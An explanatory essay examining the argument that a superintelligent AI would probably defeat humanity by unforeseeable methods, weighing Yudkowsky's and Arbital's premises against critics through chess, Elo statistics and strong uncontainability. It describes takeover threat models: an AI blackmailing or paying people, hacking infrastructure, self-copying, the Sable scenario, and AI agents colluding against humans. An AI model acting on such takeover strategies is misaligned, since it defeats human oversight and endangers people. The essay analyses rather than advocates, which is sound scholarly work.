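# Why a superintelligent AI would probably defeat humanity by methods no one can predict: the argument and its critics

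## The claim, its premises and where it comes from

The claim is that a superintelligent AI would probably win a conflict with humanity, and that people can know this without knowing how it would win. It owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. A common illustration is that someone playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, cannot predict which moves will beat them but can still expect to lose. Unlike in chess, nobody knows all the rules that would govern a conflict with a superintelligence, and humanity would start with nearly all the resources. Much of the dispute is over which side these differences favour.

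### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI that exceeds every human, and humanity collectively, at almost every mental task. This wording follows *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, as quoted in Kraus's review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). The definition includes humanity collectively because an AI could out-think each living person and still lose to eight billion of them, who divide their labour, write things down and catch one another's mistakes. The word "almost" allows for tasks that leave no room for improvement, such as tic-tac-toe. A second definition in the book, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review*, makes that exception explicit. *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, requires superiority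 to all humans on every cognitive problem, which is more than the argument needs.

The argument is about an AI that could outdo all of humanity together, and no such system exists yet. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is far short of the ability the argument assumes.

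A conflict is a situation in which the AI pursues an outcome that humans would stop if they could. The AI need not hate humans. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) repeats the book's comparison with orangutans: most people wish them well but destroy their forests anyway because they want the land. The AI wins if it brings its outcome about. Mowshowitz first writes that a superintelligence could win in a fight, then corrects this in the same sentence to achieving its goals without humans stopping it. Human extinction, the outcome named in the book's title, is one way for humanity to lose, but the argument also covers milder defeats.

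The last term, "rich domain", means a field of action that meets two conditions, given in the Arbital entry *Rich domain*. First, its options are too many and too irregular for humans to find all the best strategies. Second, what humans know of its mechanics does not let them easily rule out that someone could reach a given goal. Chess as a formal game meets the first condition but barely meets the second, since its rules are complete and no genius can move a bishop onto a square of the other colour. The entry ranks its examples from tic-tac-toe on paper up to the real world, and it puts tic-tac-toe against a live opponent above formal Go. *Real is rich* explains that a player who wants to win an actual game can annoy the opponent, bribe him with candy, swap the pieces when he looks away, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated.

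According to Arbital, size is not enough unless additional thinking also yields better results, in large steps or small ones. On a combination lock, for example, wrong numbers give no hint of the right one, so a genius guesses no better than anyone else.

### The premises

With these terms the argument has four premises:

1. A superintelligence and humanity are in conflict. (The argument assumes this.)
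2. When the gap in ability between two opponents is large enough, an observer can predict the winner without being able to predict the moves.
3. Real conflict runs through domains whose rules humans know incompletely, and an agent that knows more can use the part that humans do not know.
4. This advantage outweighs humanity's lead in numbers, equipment and control of infrastructure.

So the AI probably wins, by a method that nobody can name in advance.

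Premise 2 describes what Yudkowsky calls Vingean uncertainty, in which we are less sure of a smarter agent's next action but more sure of the result it will reach. In a chess game from the normal starting position, this premise would be enough to conclude that the smarter player will win, because the sides begin equal and both must follow the rules. The argument needs its other premises to extend that conclusion to the real world.

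Premise 3 is relevant to the objection that no one has described a convincing way for an AI to win. If the AI can use facts that humans lack, their failure to find a way is weak evidence that none exists. In the extreme case, which Arbital calls strong uncontainability, humans would not expect the plan to work even if someone showed it to them. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, gives the example of small children who plot to shut a parent in a room and eat ice cream. They fail because they do not know what it would take to keep an adult in a room. The example illustrates well how people can be unaware of what they don't know, but parents are also bigger and own the house, so it does not test premise 4.

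The argument depends most on that premise. Its original form, in Arbital's list of advanced agent properties, says only that strongly superhuman ability in psychology or engineering *could* let an AI win from a position of great material disadvantage. The entry gives the example of a superhuman Go player who beats the human champion after giving away two stones, then, in the same sentence, that of an AI that beats the world's combined armed forces after a 72-hour head start with one piece of laboratory equipment. Two stones are a modest handicap in a game where both players follow the same rules. A sceptic would mostly want to know why the same should hold against the world's armies, and the entry's only explanation is that the winner is "a sufficiently powerful AI". Some historical cases are somewhat closer in kind. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* relates how Hernán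 Cortés landed with about 500 men to conquer an empire of several million.

Some texts also state the conclusion more strongly than others. *Real is rich* proposes that people should give any superintelligence with more than minimal options at least a one-in-three chance of being cognitively uncontainable, meaning that they cannot list its strategies in advance. That chance is high enough to matter to an engineer deciding whether a safety measure is good enough, but it does not by itself support "the AI would probably win". On the Clearer Thinking podcast, MIRI's Malo Bourgon went further, saying that technologies hard to imagine today would "in principle, probably" give such an AI's side a decisive advantage over everyone else. The 2025 book omits the "probably", and Mowshowitz, who otherwise agrees with its thesis, restores it.

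A dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, shows how the premises are used. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, considered the tools that the scenario's AI might use against humanity (biotechnology, hacking, persuasion) and judged that they were far from certain to work. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* answers that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any specific plan a human could come up with. This answer follows from premises 2 to 4, but it gives no new evidence for premise 4, so someone who doubts that premise has no reason to accept it.

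### Three neighbouring claims

People often run the argument together with the claim that a superintelligence would be hostile. The two are separate factors in one product:

P(AI defeats humanity) = P(someone builds it) × P(conflict, if built) × P(AI wins, if conflict)

Only the last factor is at issue here. Readers of the book divide along this line. Piper calls Yudkowsky and Soares "straightforwardly right" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but she finished the book as unsure as she began about whether people could shape an AI's goals. Kraus regards both questions as open. He objects that intelligence is not the same as power, and that tighter security at AI companies and laboratories would remove some of the openings Yudkowsky and Soares imagine.

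The argument also doesn't require an all-powerful AI. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that even perfect play at tic-tac-toe can only draw against a human who has learned the basics. *Strong uncontainability*, the entry on agents that know facts humans lack, adds limits from nature. Chemists know enough to say that no mind could turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive reagents. The absence of visible alien civilisations is also weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, because it would be harder to explain if such travel were possible. For a superintelligence to win, there must be a way to win within such limits, and the AI must find it. Showing that many things are impossible for it refutes the argument only if they include every way to win.

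The third neighbouring claim is that humans can know nothing about a mind smarter than their own. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explicitly rejects this, as it must, because predicting that the AI will win means claiming to know something about such a mind. In the entry's example, people find a huge alien machine of unknown purpose. They could infer from its superconducting cables that its builders wanted to move electrical power efficiently, and from the quality of its design that the builders were very intelligent. AI Frontiers reports that Yudkowsky and Soares make a related distinction between "hard calls" about the details of the future and "easy calls" about where things are heading. The dispute is over whether the outcome of a conflict with a superintelligence is an easy call.

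### From Vinge to the Arbital pages

The idea began as a problem for novelists. In a passage of *True Names and Other Dangers* that Arbital reprints, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge recalled that he never wrote the sequel he thought important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that every writer who imagines an intelligence greater than their own faces the same problem, and that history would one day reach a point where extrapolation fails and humans can no longer understand the world.

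Yudkowsky agreed with half of this. In *Belief in Intelligence* (25 October 2008), he accepted that he could not predict a better player's moves, but said that believing in the player's skill meant predicting how the game would end. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city cannot predict any of the turns but is sure of the destination. This is premise 2, though the essay does not yet mention unequal armies or unknown rules.

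Stories of how an AI might become dominant came from a related debate about how quickly machine intelligence could grow. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites Yudkowsky in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 as arguing that a fast leap was possible, and as each describing a hypothetical AI that rapidly gains an advantage over humanity. Kraus's list of works on catastrophic threats from future AI begins with Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*, followed by books by Max Tegmark (2017), Stuart Russell (2019) and Darren McKee (2023).

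The Arbital entries supplied most of the argument's vocabulary, including rich domains, cognitive uncontainability and its strong form, as well as the statement about material disadvantage that became premise 4. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy then introduced the idea to academic writing. He treats cognitive uncontainability as another name for the unpredictability of AI and relates it to theorems such as Rice's, which shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial behaviour. The connection is weaker than it looks, because Rice's theorem applies to unintelligent programs as well as intelligent ones and so gives no reason to expect an unpredictable program to win.

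### "We'd Lose"

The fullest popular statement of the argument is chapter 6 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled "We'd Lose". The book's online companion lists questions that the chapter takes up: how an AI could beat humanity in a fight, how it could threaten anyone from inside a computer, whether the argument involves physically impossible technology, and whether a decisive technological lead would take a long time to build.

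Proponents answer that an AI running on a computer could still affect the physical world through the internet. It could pay or blackmail people, break into the systems that run infrastructure, and eventually control machinery of its own. Their existence proof is Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X. According to AI Frontiers, it asked its audience for funds to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. The case shows that a program can acquire a fortune, but it did so through donations and nobody was trying to stop it, whereas in a conflict someone would be.

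The authors hold that intelligence made humans the dominant species, and that a greater intelligence would take that position from them. Kraus lists the advantages they claim it would have: strategies from fields of science that humans have not yet worked out, larger memory, the ability to copy itself within minutes, freedom from some human irrationality, and speed. Transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, and the companion page *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* estimates that an AI on existing hardware would probably think at least 10,000 times faster than a human. The authors compare the mismatch to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.

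According to Mowshowitz, the chapter answers the charge of impossible technology with a sort of quiz on what a superintelligence could do. Some feats that sound absurd, such as a device that copies itself or one that turns air into wood, are things grass and trees already do. The chapter also recalls that people ridiculed Yudkowsky for saying a superintelligence could solve special cases of protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape. The AI company DeepMind later solved far more of the problem with a system that was nothing like a superintelligence. This is a good reason to be wary of trusting one's sense of the absurd, though one successful prediction doesn't show how often such predictions fail. Mowshowitz thinks the AI would get what it wants even if all exotic inventions were ruled out. If he is right, premise 3 matters less than Yudkowsky's presentation suggests, and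 premise 4 has to rest on speed, numbers of copies and better planning with known tools.

According to Kraus, the authors think a superintelligence would save time by simulating what it could, extracting more from existing data, allowing wide margins for error where it remained unsure, and using its first experiments to build faster laboratories. He grants that these methods could speed up research a great deal but doubts that they would make the most ambitious inventions easy, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

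The book's second part tells a story in which an AI named Sable takes over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer it as a forecast. Sable tries several tactics at many points, and the plot does not depend on which one works. Mowshowitz nevertheless identifies steps the story does depend on, which are that Sable's many instances work together, no other AI is close to it in ability, and humans never mount a coordinated response. The absence of a comparable AI is also implicit in the phrase "a conflict between a superintelligence and humanity", which has two sides and gives humanity no machine of similar strength. Kraus thinks there could easily be billions of highly competent AI agents by then, some of them opposed to any single agent's takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side either, and that the agents might make a deal with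 one another that excludes humans.

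## Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

People often predict who will win a game without being able to predict the moves. Premise 2 can still sound like a contradiction, because the moves produce the result. Chess is a good example of why such predictions work and what they depend on.

### Vinge's Principle

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. If an amateur could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in every position, she could make those moves herself against Kasparov and play as well as Deep Blue. But she plays far worse than that, so she can't predict every move Deep Blue would make.

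Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Even Deep Blue's programmers could not work out in their heads what it would play next, because it played better than they did.

A reader of the entry objected that someone could carry out every computation in Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper, and so predict each move. On this view the machine is only faster than people, not more intelligent. The entry allows for the objection by limiting its claim to prediction without machine aid. Someone who worked through the program by hand would be running Deep Blue, but far too slowly to predict even one move before the game ended. Still, the reader has a point, because the principle rests on limits of time and computing power and doesn't imply that a smarter agent's reasoning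 is beyond human understanding in some deeper way.

The principle is also narrower than people sometimes assume. It rules out predicting every move exactly, but an amateur can foresee many of a strong player's moves, such as an obvious recapture. She would have found most of those moves herself, and she loses because of the others. The principle also assumes that anyone who knows a move can make it. This is true in chess, where anyone can push a pawn, but a spectator who predicts that a sprinter will finish in under ten seconds does not become any faster. In a conflict with an AI, the principle therefore concerns the AI's choices rather than its abilities. Humans might foresee that it would make copies of itself, for example, and still be unable to match or prevent this.

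### What the observer does know

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew that it selected moves leading to positions it evaluated as good for itself, with the aim of winning. Being unable to predict a program's moves while knowing its aim is called Vingean uncertainty, and it grows as the program gets stronger.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that one chess player is better than another if the belief doesn't help predict their moves. He imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to distinguish their levels of skill, so he would guess either player's next move by looking for the best move he could find, and in any given position his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better changes only his forecast of the final position, which he expects to be one of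 the vast number in which Kasparov has won. The belief is testable because a draw or a win for Mr. G would count against it.

Several readers thought Yudkowsky was making something ordinary seem mysterious. One pointed to a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but anyone can predict the temperature. The thermostat selects its actions to produce that temperature, just as Kasparov selects his moves to win. Another reader brought up pinball, where nobody can calculate the ball's path but everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom.

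The thermostat is a fair comparison with Kasparov, but the pinball machine is not, as a third reader showed. Someone who knows the chance of the ball going left or right at each bumper can prove from those chances alone that it will reach the bottom. But an observer could have a probability for each of Kasparov's moves and still mispredict the outcome of the game unless she also knew that he was trying to win.

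### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital makes this difference precise with a thought experiment. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (24 October 2008) contains an older version, in which the machine imitates Kasparov.

Before each of Deep Blue's turns, the amateur playing against it writes down a probability for every legal move. Her forecasts only need to be well calibrated, which means that moves she gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. If Deep Blue has twenty legal moves and she knows nothing about chess beyond the rules, she can give each move 5% and be perfectly calibrated. Some readers of the 2008 essay complained that this is a low standard, since someone who knows nothing can meet it. They are right, but the thought experiment only requires her probabilities to reflect her ignorance honestly.

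A second machine, RandomBlue, now replaces Deep Blue. On each turn it picks a move at random, using the probabilities on the amateur's list. If she gave a bishop move a 30% chance of being Deep Blue's choice, RandomBlue plays it with a 30% chance. Her predictions for any single turn are therefore the same for both opponents, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and can hope to beat RandomBlue. If she used the flat list, which gave every move 5%, RandomBlue makes legal moves at random and will soon lose its queen.

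An invented example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the opponent has only two moves worth considering and will play strongly after this turn. One is a quiet move, after which the amateur gives the opponent a 70% chance of winning. The other is a queen sacrifice. She thinks it is 90% likely to be a blunder, which would cut the opponent's chance to 20%, and 10% likely to be brilliant, which would raise it to 95%. She can't tell which it is, but she trusts that Deep Blue can, so she expects Deep Blue to sacrifice the queen only if the idea works, which she thinks is 10% likely. RandomBlue uses her 10% as its own probability of sacrificing the queen.

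| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sacrifice | 10% | 10% |
| Opponent's chance of winning, before the move | 72.5% | 65.75% |
| Opponent's chance of winning, after the sacrifice | 95% | 27.5% |

In the last row, the amateur's estimate of Deep Blue's chances rises to 95%, because its choice of the sacrifice shows that the brilliant idea exists. RandomBlue chose the same move by lottery, so she still thinks it is probably a blunder. Her estimate of RandomBlue's chances falls to the weighted average of the two possibilities, 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 95% = 27.5%.

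Arbital argues that when Deep Blue plays a move an observer thought unlikely, the move is usually much better than she thought. Deep Blue's search rated it above every alternative, including the one she expected. The expected move may have been worse than she thought, but that alone would not usually put the surprising move ahead of all the others.

All of this depends on her limited computing power. Every fact that decides whether the sacrifice works is on the board, but she lacks logical omniscience, the ability to know everything that follows from what she already knows. With unlimited computing power, she could work out what Deep Blue's program would play and give that move 100%. RandomBlue, drawing from her list, would then always play the same move as Deep Blue. A reader of the 2008 essay described a similar limit, in which a Kasparov clever enough to solve chess would be no stronger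 than a random player built from his own forecasts. The gap in strength between RandomBlue and Deep Blue reflects how much the observer cannot work out.

Another reader noticed that an opponent who moves at random is also unpredictable but will predictably lose, so unpredictability alone is not a sign of ability. Prospect's *The next move* quotes Kasparov as saying of the 1997 match, "When I see something that is beyond my understanding, I'm afraid." Fear is a sensible reaction to a strange move when there is already reason to think the opponent is strong. Similarly, baffling behaviour by an AI would be evidence of a hidden plan only if there were separate evidence that the AI was good at planning.

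### Playing against what one cannot see

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has considered how a weaker player should account for a stronger opponent. He argues that players with limited computing power have to reason about what they fail to see. The classic method of choosing a chess move, minimax search, assumes that each side will make its best move and works backwards from the end of the game. This would be enough for a player with unlimited computing power. Real players cannot search that far, and minimax gives them no way to allow for an opponent who has noticed something they missed.

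A player should judge a position partly by how it looks and partly by the fact that a capable opponent chose to let it arise. The second consideration deserves more weight when the opponent had better options. A pointless-looking queen sacrifice is probably a trap if the opponent had plenty of good moves, but it might just be desperation if the opponent was already losing. A player who sees a checkmate in one move should usually conclude that even a capable opponent has blundered, because there is little room for a hidden idea. Ngo suggests starting from robust judgements like this one and working outwards to less certain ones, but he says he doesn't yet know how to turn this into an algorithm.

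Ngo also recommends that a player who is ahead play solidly, even if this gives up part of the lead, and that a player who is behind complicate the game in the hope of a mistake. If humanity began a conflict with nearly all the resources, it would be the player who is ahead, and Ngo's advice would be to keep the situation simple enough that people could trust their own reading of it. A superintelligence might not let them do so, but our inability to predict its moves does not imply that all human strategies are equally bad.

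### Putting a number on the gap

Premise 2 requires the gap in ability to be "large enough". Chess players can say how large a gap is, because they have the Elo rating, a number for playing strength named after its inventor, Arpad Elo. FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted the system in 1970, according to Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. The formula is:

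E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_own)/400))

Here E is a player's expected score per game, with one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss. Two players with the same rating each expect half a point. Every 400 rating points of difference multiplies the ratio of their expected scores by ten. A favourite rated 400 points higher should therefore score ten points for each one the opponent scores, and a favourite rated 800 points higher should score a hundred.

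The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, estimated his own rating at about 1100 and compared it with those of a chess master (about 2200), Magnus Carlsen (2853) and the program Stockfish 14 (an estimated 3549). The gap between him and the master is 1100 points. Dividing that by 400 gives 2.75, and 10 to the power of 2.75 is about 562, so his expected score is 1/(1 + 562), or about 1/563. The same calculation gives his expected scores against Carlsen and Stockfish.

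| Opponent | Rating | Gap | Expected score of a player rated 1100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess master | 2200 | 1100 | about 1 in 560 |
| Magnus Carlsen | 2853 | 1753 | about 1 in 24,000 |
| Stockfish 14 | 3549 | 2449 | about 1 in 1.3 million |

The formula gives expected scores, which count a draw as half a win, although titotal calls these figures chances of victory. An expected score of 1 in 1.3 million could mean one draw in roughly 660,000 games and no wins.

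The figures are also much less exact than they look, partly because they lie far outside the range in which anyone has checked the formula. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, used 7,674,837 games from FIDE-registered tournaments, but compared his model with the formula only for rating gaps of up to 600 points. Even within that range, he had much less data for large gaps. Among games in which the players' ratings averaged about 2000, 40,763 were between players of about equal strength and only 5,460 had White about 400 points weaker. The gap between titotal and Stockfish is four times as wide as the widest in Milvang's comparison. Even the 696-point gap between Stockfish and Carlsen, the best human player, is outside that range.

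The formula has also been wrong within the range where there are plenty of games. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, a report for FIDE, Sonas (2024) compared the federation's table of expected scores with five years of real results. Favourites with a 200-point lead were expected to score 76% but scored only 68%. Players rated near 1000 were expected to score 8% against players rated near 1400 but scored 19%. Sonas concluded that the ratings were too spread out, and that between 1000 and 2000 the real differences in strength were only about 60% of the published ones. He thought the main cause was that new players entered with ratings below their true strength and then took points from their opponents.

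In March 2024 FIDE corrected for this by raising the ratings of players below 2000, with the largest increases at the bottom. A player on 1100 moved up to about 1460 without playing any better. Putting 1460 into the formula gives an expected score of about 1 in 72 against the master, 1 in 3,000 against Carlsen and 1 in 170,000 against Stockfish. Each figure is about eight times the old one. (The correction left ratings above 2000 alone, so the opponents' numbers stay the same.)

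At the widest rating gaps, the formula may well err in the other direction and overstate the weaker player's chances. In titotal's view, his real chance against Stockfish was probably much lower than the formula's figure, and about equal to the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program. He wrote that his chance against Carlsen would depend less on the ratings than on whether Carlsen was drunk. When one side is too strong to lose through ordinary play, any upsets come from events that the formula leaves out.

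An amateur who plays Stockfish from the normal starting position will still lose, whether their true chance of winning is one in a hundred thousand or one in a hundred million. But the uncertainty about that figure means we should not carry the extreme confidence of the chess example over to a war. Far more can happen in a war that a model would leave out, and it could help either side.

### What the inference needs

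The prediction about Stockfish rests on several facts about chess that are easy to overlook.

Predicting the winner this way assumes, among other things, that the observer knows the player's goal. If Kasparov were trying to lose to a child without the child noticing, his skill would make him less likely to win. In the airport example, Yudkowsky has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight. In a conflict, an observer can know that the AI will try to avoid being stopped without knowing what outcome it is pursuing. Arbital makes a similar point, that people may be surer of an agent's intermediate strategies than of its final goals.

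The domain also has to be rich, which tic-tac-toe is not. If a superintelligence played tic-tac-toe against an adult who knows the game, Vinge's Principle would fail, because the adult could work out which moves are sound and predict that the AI would choose one of them. The prediction of victory would fail as well, because the AI's extra intelligence would give it no advantage and the game would be a draw. Each player would score half a point per game, and in the Elo formula an expected score of one half means equal ratings.

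Whether a domain is rich depends partly on who is playing. Computers have solved checkers, for example, but a person without a computer cannot find the perfect moves, so a stronger player can beat that person in unexpected ways.

Confidence in predicting the winner also depends on how much luck a domain involves and how far apart in ability its competitors can be. The University at Buffalo describes a sports league of fairly evenly matched teams, in which the worst team beats the best in about one match in twenty. A fan who bets on the best team will usually be right, but can't be nearly as sure as someone who bets on Stockfish. Nobody has measured how war compares with chess or a sports league in these respects. If chance plays a large part in war, the AI needs a larger advantage in ability for us to be equally confident that it would win.

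The observer needs evidence of strength that does not come from predicting moves because, by Vinge's Principle, an observer who could verify each move as the best one would be as good as the player. In chess, that evidence comes from results. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* said of Kasparov that we know almost nothing about how he wins, but his record shows that he can beat all ordinary masters, and "knowing that he can, we can predict that he will."

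### A record in chess and none in war

Stockfish's superiority at chess can be observed in its record of games, but a superintelligence would have no record of war with humanity. Proponents of the argument therefore have to infer that it would be superior in such a conflict. If they are right, there would be no second conflict from which to learn.

Calling Kasparov intelligent implies a prediction about his results that could prove wrong. *The Futility of Intelligence* argues that the word often tells us less when people talk about future AI. It takes a typical claim, that a superhuman intelligence could use the internet to gain physical tools and more computing power, and replaces "intelligence" with "magic". It argues that the new sentence is compatible with exactly the same outcomes. This criticism would be unfair to someone predicting that Stockfish will beat an amateur, because thousands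 of games support that prediction, but it is harder to dismiss when there is no such record.

People also misjudge strength when the record is short. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue*, McDermott (1997) recalled telling students in his artificial intelligence course, after Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996, that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. Deep Blue won the next year. McDermott had a real result to go on, but it came from a weaker machine. Anyone who infers from the failures of present AI systems that a superintelligence would fail, or from their successes that it would win, is likewise relying on the record of a different system.

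The defender's best reply is that people can predict success at a new task from ability shown in many others. Yudkowsky can expect his friend to reach the airport, even if the friend has never driven him there before, because he knows that the friend can plan a journey and knows the city. A conflict consists largely of mental tasks at which a superintelligence would by definition be better, including predicting the other side's actions, designing equipment, finding weaknesses, persuading people, and planning for contingencies. If an AI had shown that it was better than any group of humans at each of these, it would be strange to expect it to be worse than them at combining these tasks merely because it had never done so in a war.

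The reply works only if the ability is general, because strength in one domain is weak evidence of strength in others. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else. Prospect called people's dread after the match misplaced for this reason, since the machine's only notable ability was finding "the least bad next move". The more kinds of tasks an AI already does better than people, the more reason there is to expect it to outdo them at a new one.

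A later chess program, DeepMind's AlphaZero, supports the reply up to a point. It became far stronger than any human without learning from human games. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI* proposes a contest in which all the world's grandmasters agree on a single move a day against AlphaZero. Its author would bet his life savings that AlphaZero would win a hundred games before the humans won one. Nobody has held this contest, so the bet is itself an inference from ability shown elsewhere, though most chess players would probably agree with it. The contest also bears on whether humans could make up for their weakness by working together, as they would have to in a conflict.

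But AlphaZero knew the complete rules of chess and could practise against itself as often as it liked. An AI cannot practise a war against humanity unless its model of the world is good enough to simulate one. Similarly, a brilliant planner driving to the airport in an unfamiliar city might still miss the flight. A superintelligence would probably learn its surroundings faster than any human, but how completely it could learn them before it had to act depends on the world as well as on the AI.

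Broad ability is good evidence that a superintelligence would be the better strategist and that its plans would include moves humans failed to foresee. But we can't infer from it how large the advantage would be in a real conflict, because there is no Elo rating for humanity acting together and no scale for comparing it with the AI. The Elo formula also doesn't account for the fact that humans would start with control of the armies, the power stations and the buildings that house the AI's computers.

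## Winning with facts the opponent does not know

Someone who plays Stockfish knows every rule of the game, so they can be certain of some things. For example, a player with only a king left can never checkmate anyone, however brilliant they are. If people knew the rules of the world as completely, they might be able to prove that nothing the AI could do would overcome humanity's material lead. According to Premise 3, they don't know those rules that well. Chess cannot illustrate this, so the argument also requires the idea that one side can use facts the other side lacks.

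### Strategies that people cannot list or recognise

An agent is cognitively uncontainable when an observer cannot list its strategies in advance. This depends on the observer and the domain as well as on the agent.

An agent is usually cognitively uncontainable because it is smarter than the observer, but Arbital describes another reason. An AI could be less capable than a human overall and still surprise people, because it searches among options that humans handle badly. *Rich domain* mentions an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by random variation and selection. It had to produce a clock circuit and did so by turning transistors into a radio. The algorithm did not understand radio and could not have outwitted anyone. Cognitive uncontainability therefore does not prove ability, and the argument needs separate grounds for thinking the AI is capable.

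Strong uncontainability adds that the agent knows facts the observer lacks, and can use them to form strategies that the observer would not expect to work even after seeing them in full. If K is what the observer knows and F is the missing facts, there is some strategy s for which:

P(s works | K) is low, but P(s works | K and F) is high

The observer has already seen s, so a lack of imagination is no longer the problem. An amateur who sees only the first move of a queen sacrifice may also think it a blunder, but if someone shows her the whole plan, with an answer to each of her replies, she can check it using rules she already knows. In a strongly uncontainable plan, the complete description still leaves her unconvinced. (The border isn't sharp, since some chess plans are too long for anyone to check.)

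### Cooling a house in the tenth century

The standard example is an air conditioner. Someone from the 10th century would understand the problem of a hot house and could suggest sensible solutions, such as building in a cooler place or diverting a stream through the living room. In a dry country they might hang wet cloth in the doorway, because air cools as it dries the cloth. They would not think of an air conditioner or be impressed by a correct drawing of one.

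An air conditioner moves heat out of a house by sending a fluid, the refrigerant, round a closed loop of pipe:

1. Indoors, liquid refrigerant at low pressure boils inside a coil. Boiling takes up heat, which comes from the air in the room.
2. A compressor, driven by an electric motor, squeezes the vapour. This raises its pressure and makes it hotter than the air outdoors.
3. In a second coil outdoors, the condenser, the hot vapour gives up its heat and turns back into liquid.
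4. The liquid passes through a narrow opening, the expansion valve, into the low-pressure side. Some of it boils at once, which chills the rest, and the cold mixture returns to the indoor coil.

The cycle works because a liquid boils at a higher temperature under higher pressure. R-134a, for many years the usual refrigerant in cars, boils at about −26°C at normal atmospheric pressure, at about 5°C under three and a half times that pressure, and at about 50°C under thirteen times. It can therefore boil in a room at 25°C and condense outdoors at 40°C.

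The 10th-century observer does not know that boiling depends on pressure, that squeezing a vapour heats it, that some substances boil far below the freezing point of water, or that electricity can turn a motor. Without those facts, the drawing shows a sealed pipe and a pump that gets hot, which looks more like a way to heat a house than to cool one. Building it might even confirm the observer's doubts, because if they filled the loop with water at ordinary pressure, the water would stay liquid in both coils and the pump would warm it slightly.

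But if someone switched on a working machine, the observer would feel the cold air and need no theory to believe that it works. Strong uncontainability only concerns judging a plan before anyone carries it out. In a conflict, that is when the judgement is most useful, because the other side can still prevent the plan.

### Three kinds of unknown

A person can misjudge a plan for at least three reasons, and critics and defenders of the argument often have different ones in mind.

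A person may overlook an option even when they know all the relevant rules. For example, a chess player who misses a knight fork knows how knights move, and sees the fork as soon as someone points to the square.

The person may know the basic laws but not what follows from them. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found that a ceramic made of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen begins to lose its electrical resistance at about 35 degrees above absolute zero, some 12 degrees warmer than the previous record. The quantum mechanics governing its electrons was about sixty years old, but nobody had derived this result from it, because the equations for so many interacting electrons are too hard to solve. Most ceramics are insulators, so the material would have seemed unpromising to most physicists in 1985. Physicists still disagree about why it loses its resistance.

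The opponent may also not know the law itself. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun could have been shining for only tens of millions of years. He knew about gravity and chemical burning but not nuclear reactions, so he could not have calculated the right answer from the physics of his day.

Premise 3 can hold even if people know all the relevant laws of nature, as long as they would judge a winning plan to be hopeless. They could make this mistake because they don't know a law or because they couldn't work out a consequence of one they know, and the AI benefits equally in both cases. People could also lose a war to a plan they had merely overlooked, but they could recognise such a plan once they saw it and perhaps block it.

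The air conditioner example is slightly misleading. The 10th century lacked the laws of thermodynamics as well as their consequences, so the example suggests that a superintelligence would need new physics. Critics may well be right that physicists already know the laws governing everyday matter, but knowing those laws doesn't tell us everything that can be built from that matter. *Is Molecular Nanotechnology "Scientific"?* says that there may be no new quarks, but ["on higher levels of organization, new things happen all the time"]. The same essay also argues that being the best extrapolation from present knowledge doesn't make a claim true, and that belief in a nanofactory, a machine for building things at the molecular scale, will not be scientific until someone makes one. This point counts against the AI, because an unknown consequence of known laws may turn out to be useless, and a superintelligence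 might not be able to tell by thought alone.

### Arguing from past surprises

One of the two main arguments for expecting strong uncontainability starts from domains that are complicated and only partly understood, such as human psychology. Many ways of influencing people were surprising when someone first found them, so there are probably others still to find. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether any of the undiscovered facts would decide a conflict.

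People also underestimate what someone can do with facts that are already available. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* gives the example of Trevor Rainbolt, known for guessing where photographs were taken, who correctly identified a picture of plain blue sky as taken in Indonesia. Most people would have called this impossible. But the example comes from an eight-minute video of his feats, which doesn't show how often he gets such pictures wrong.

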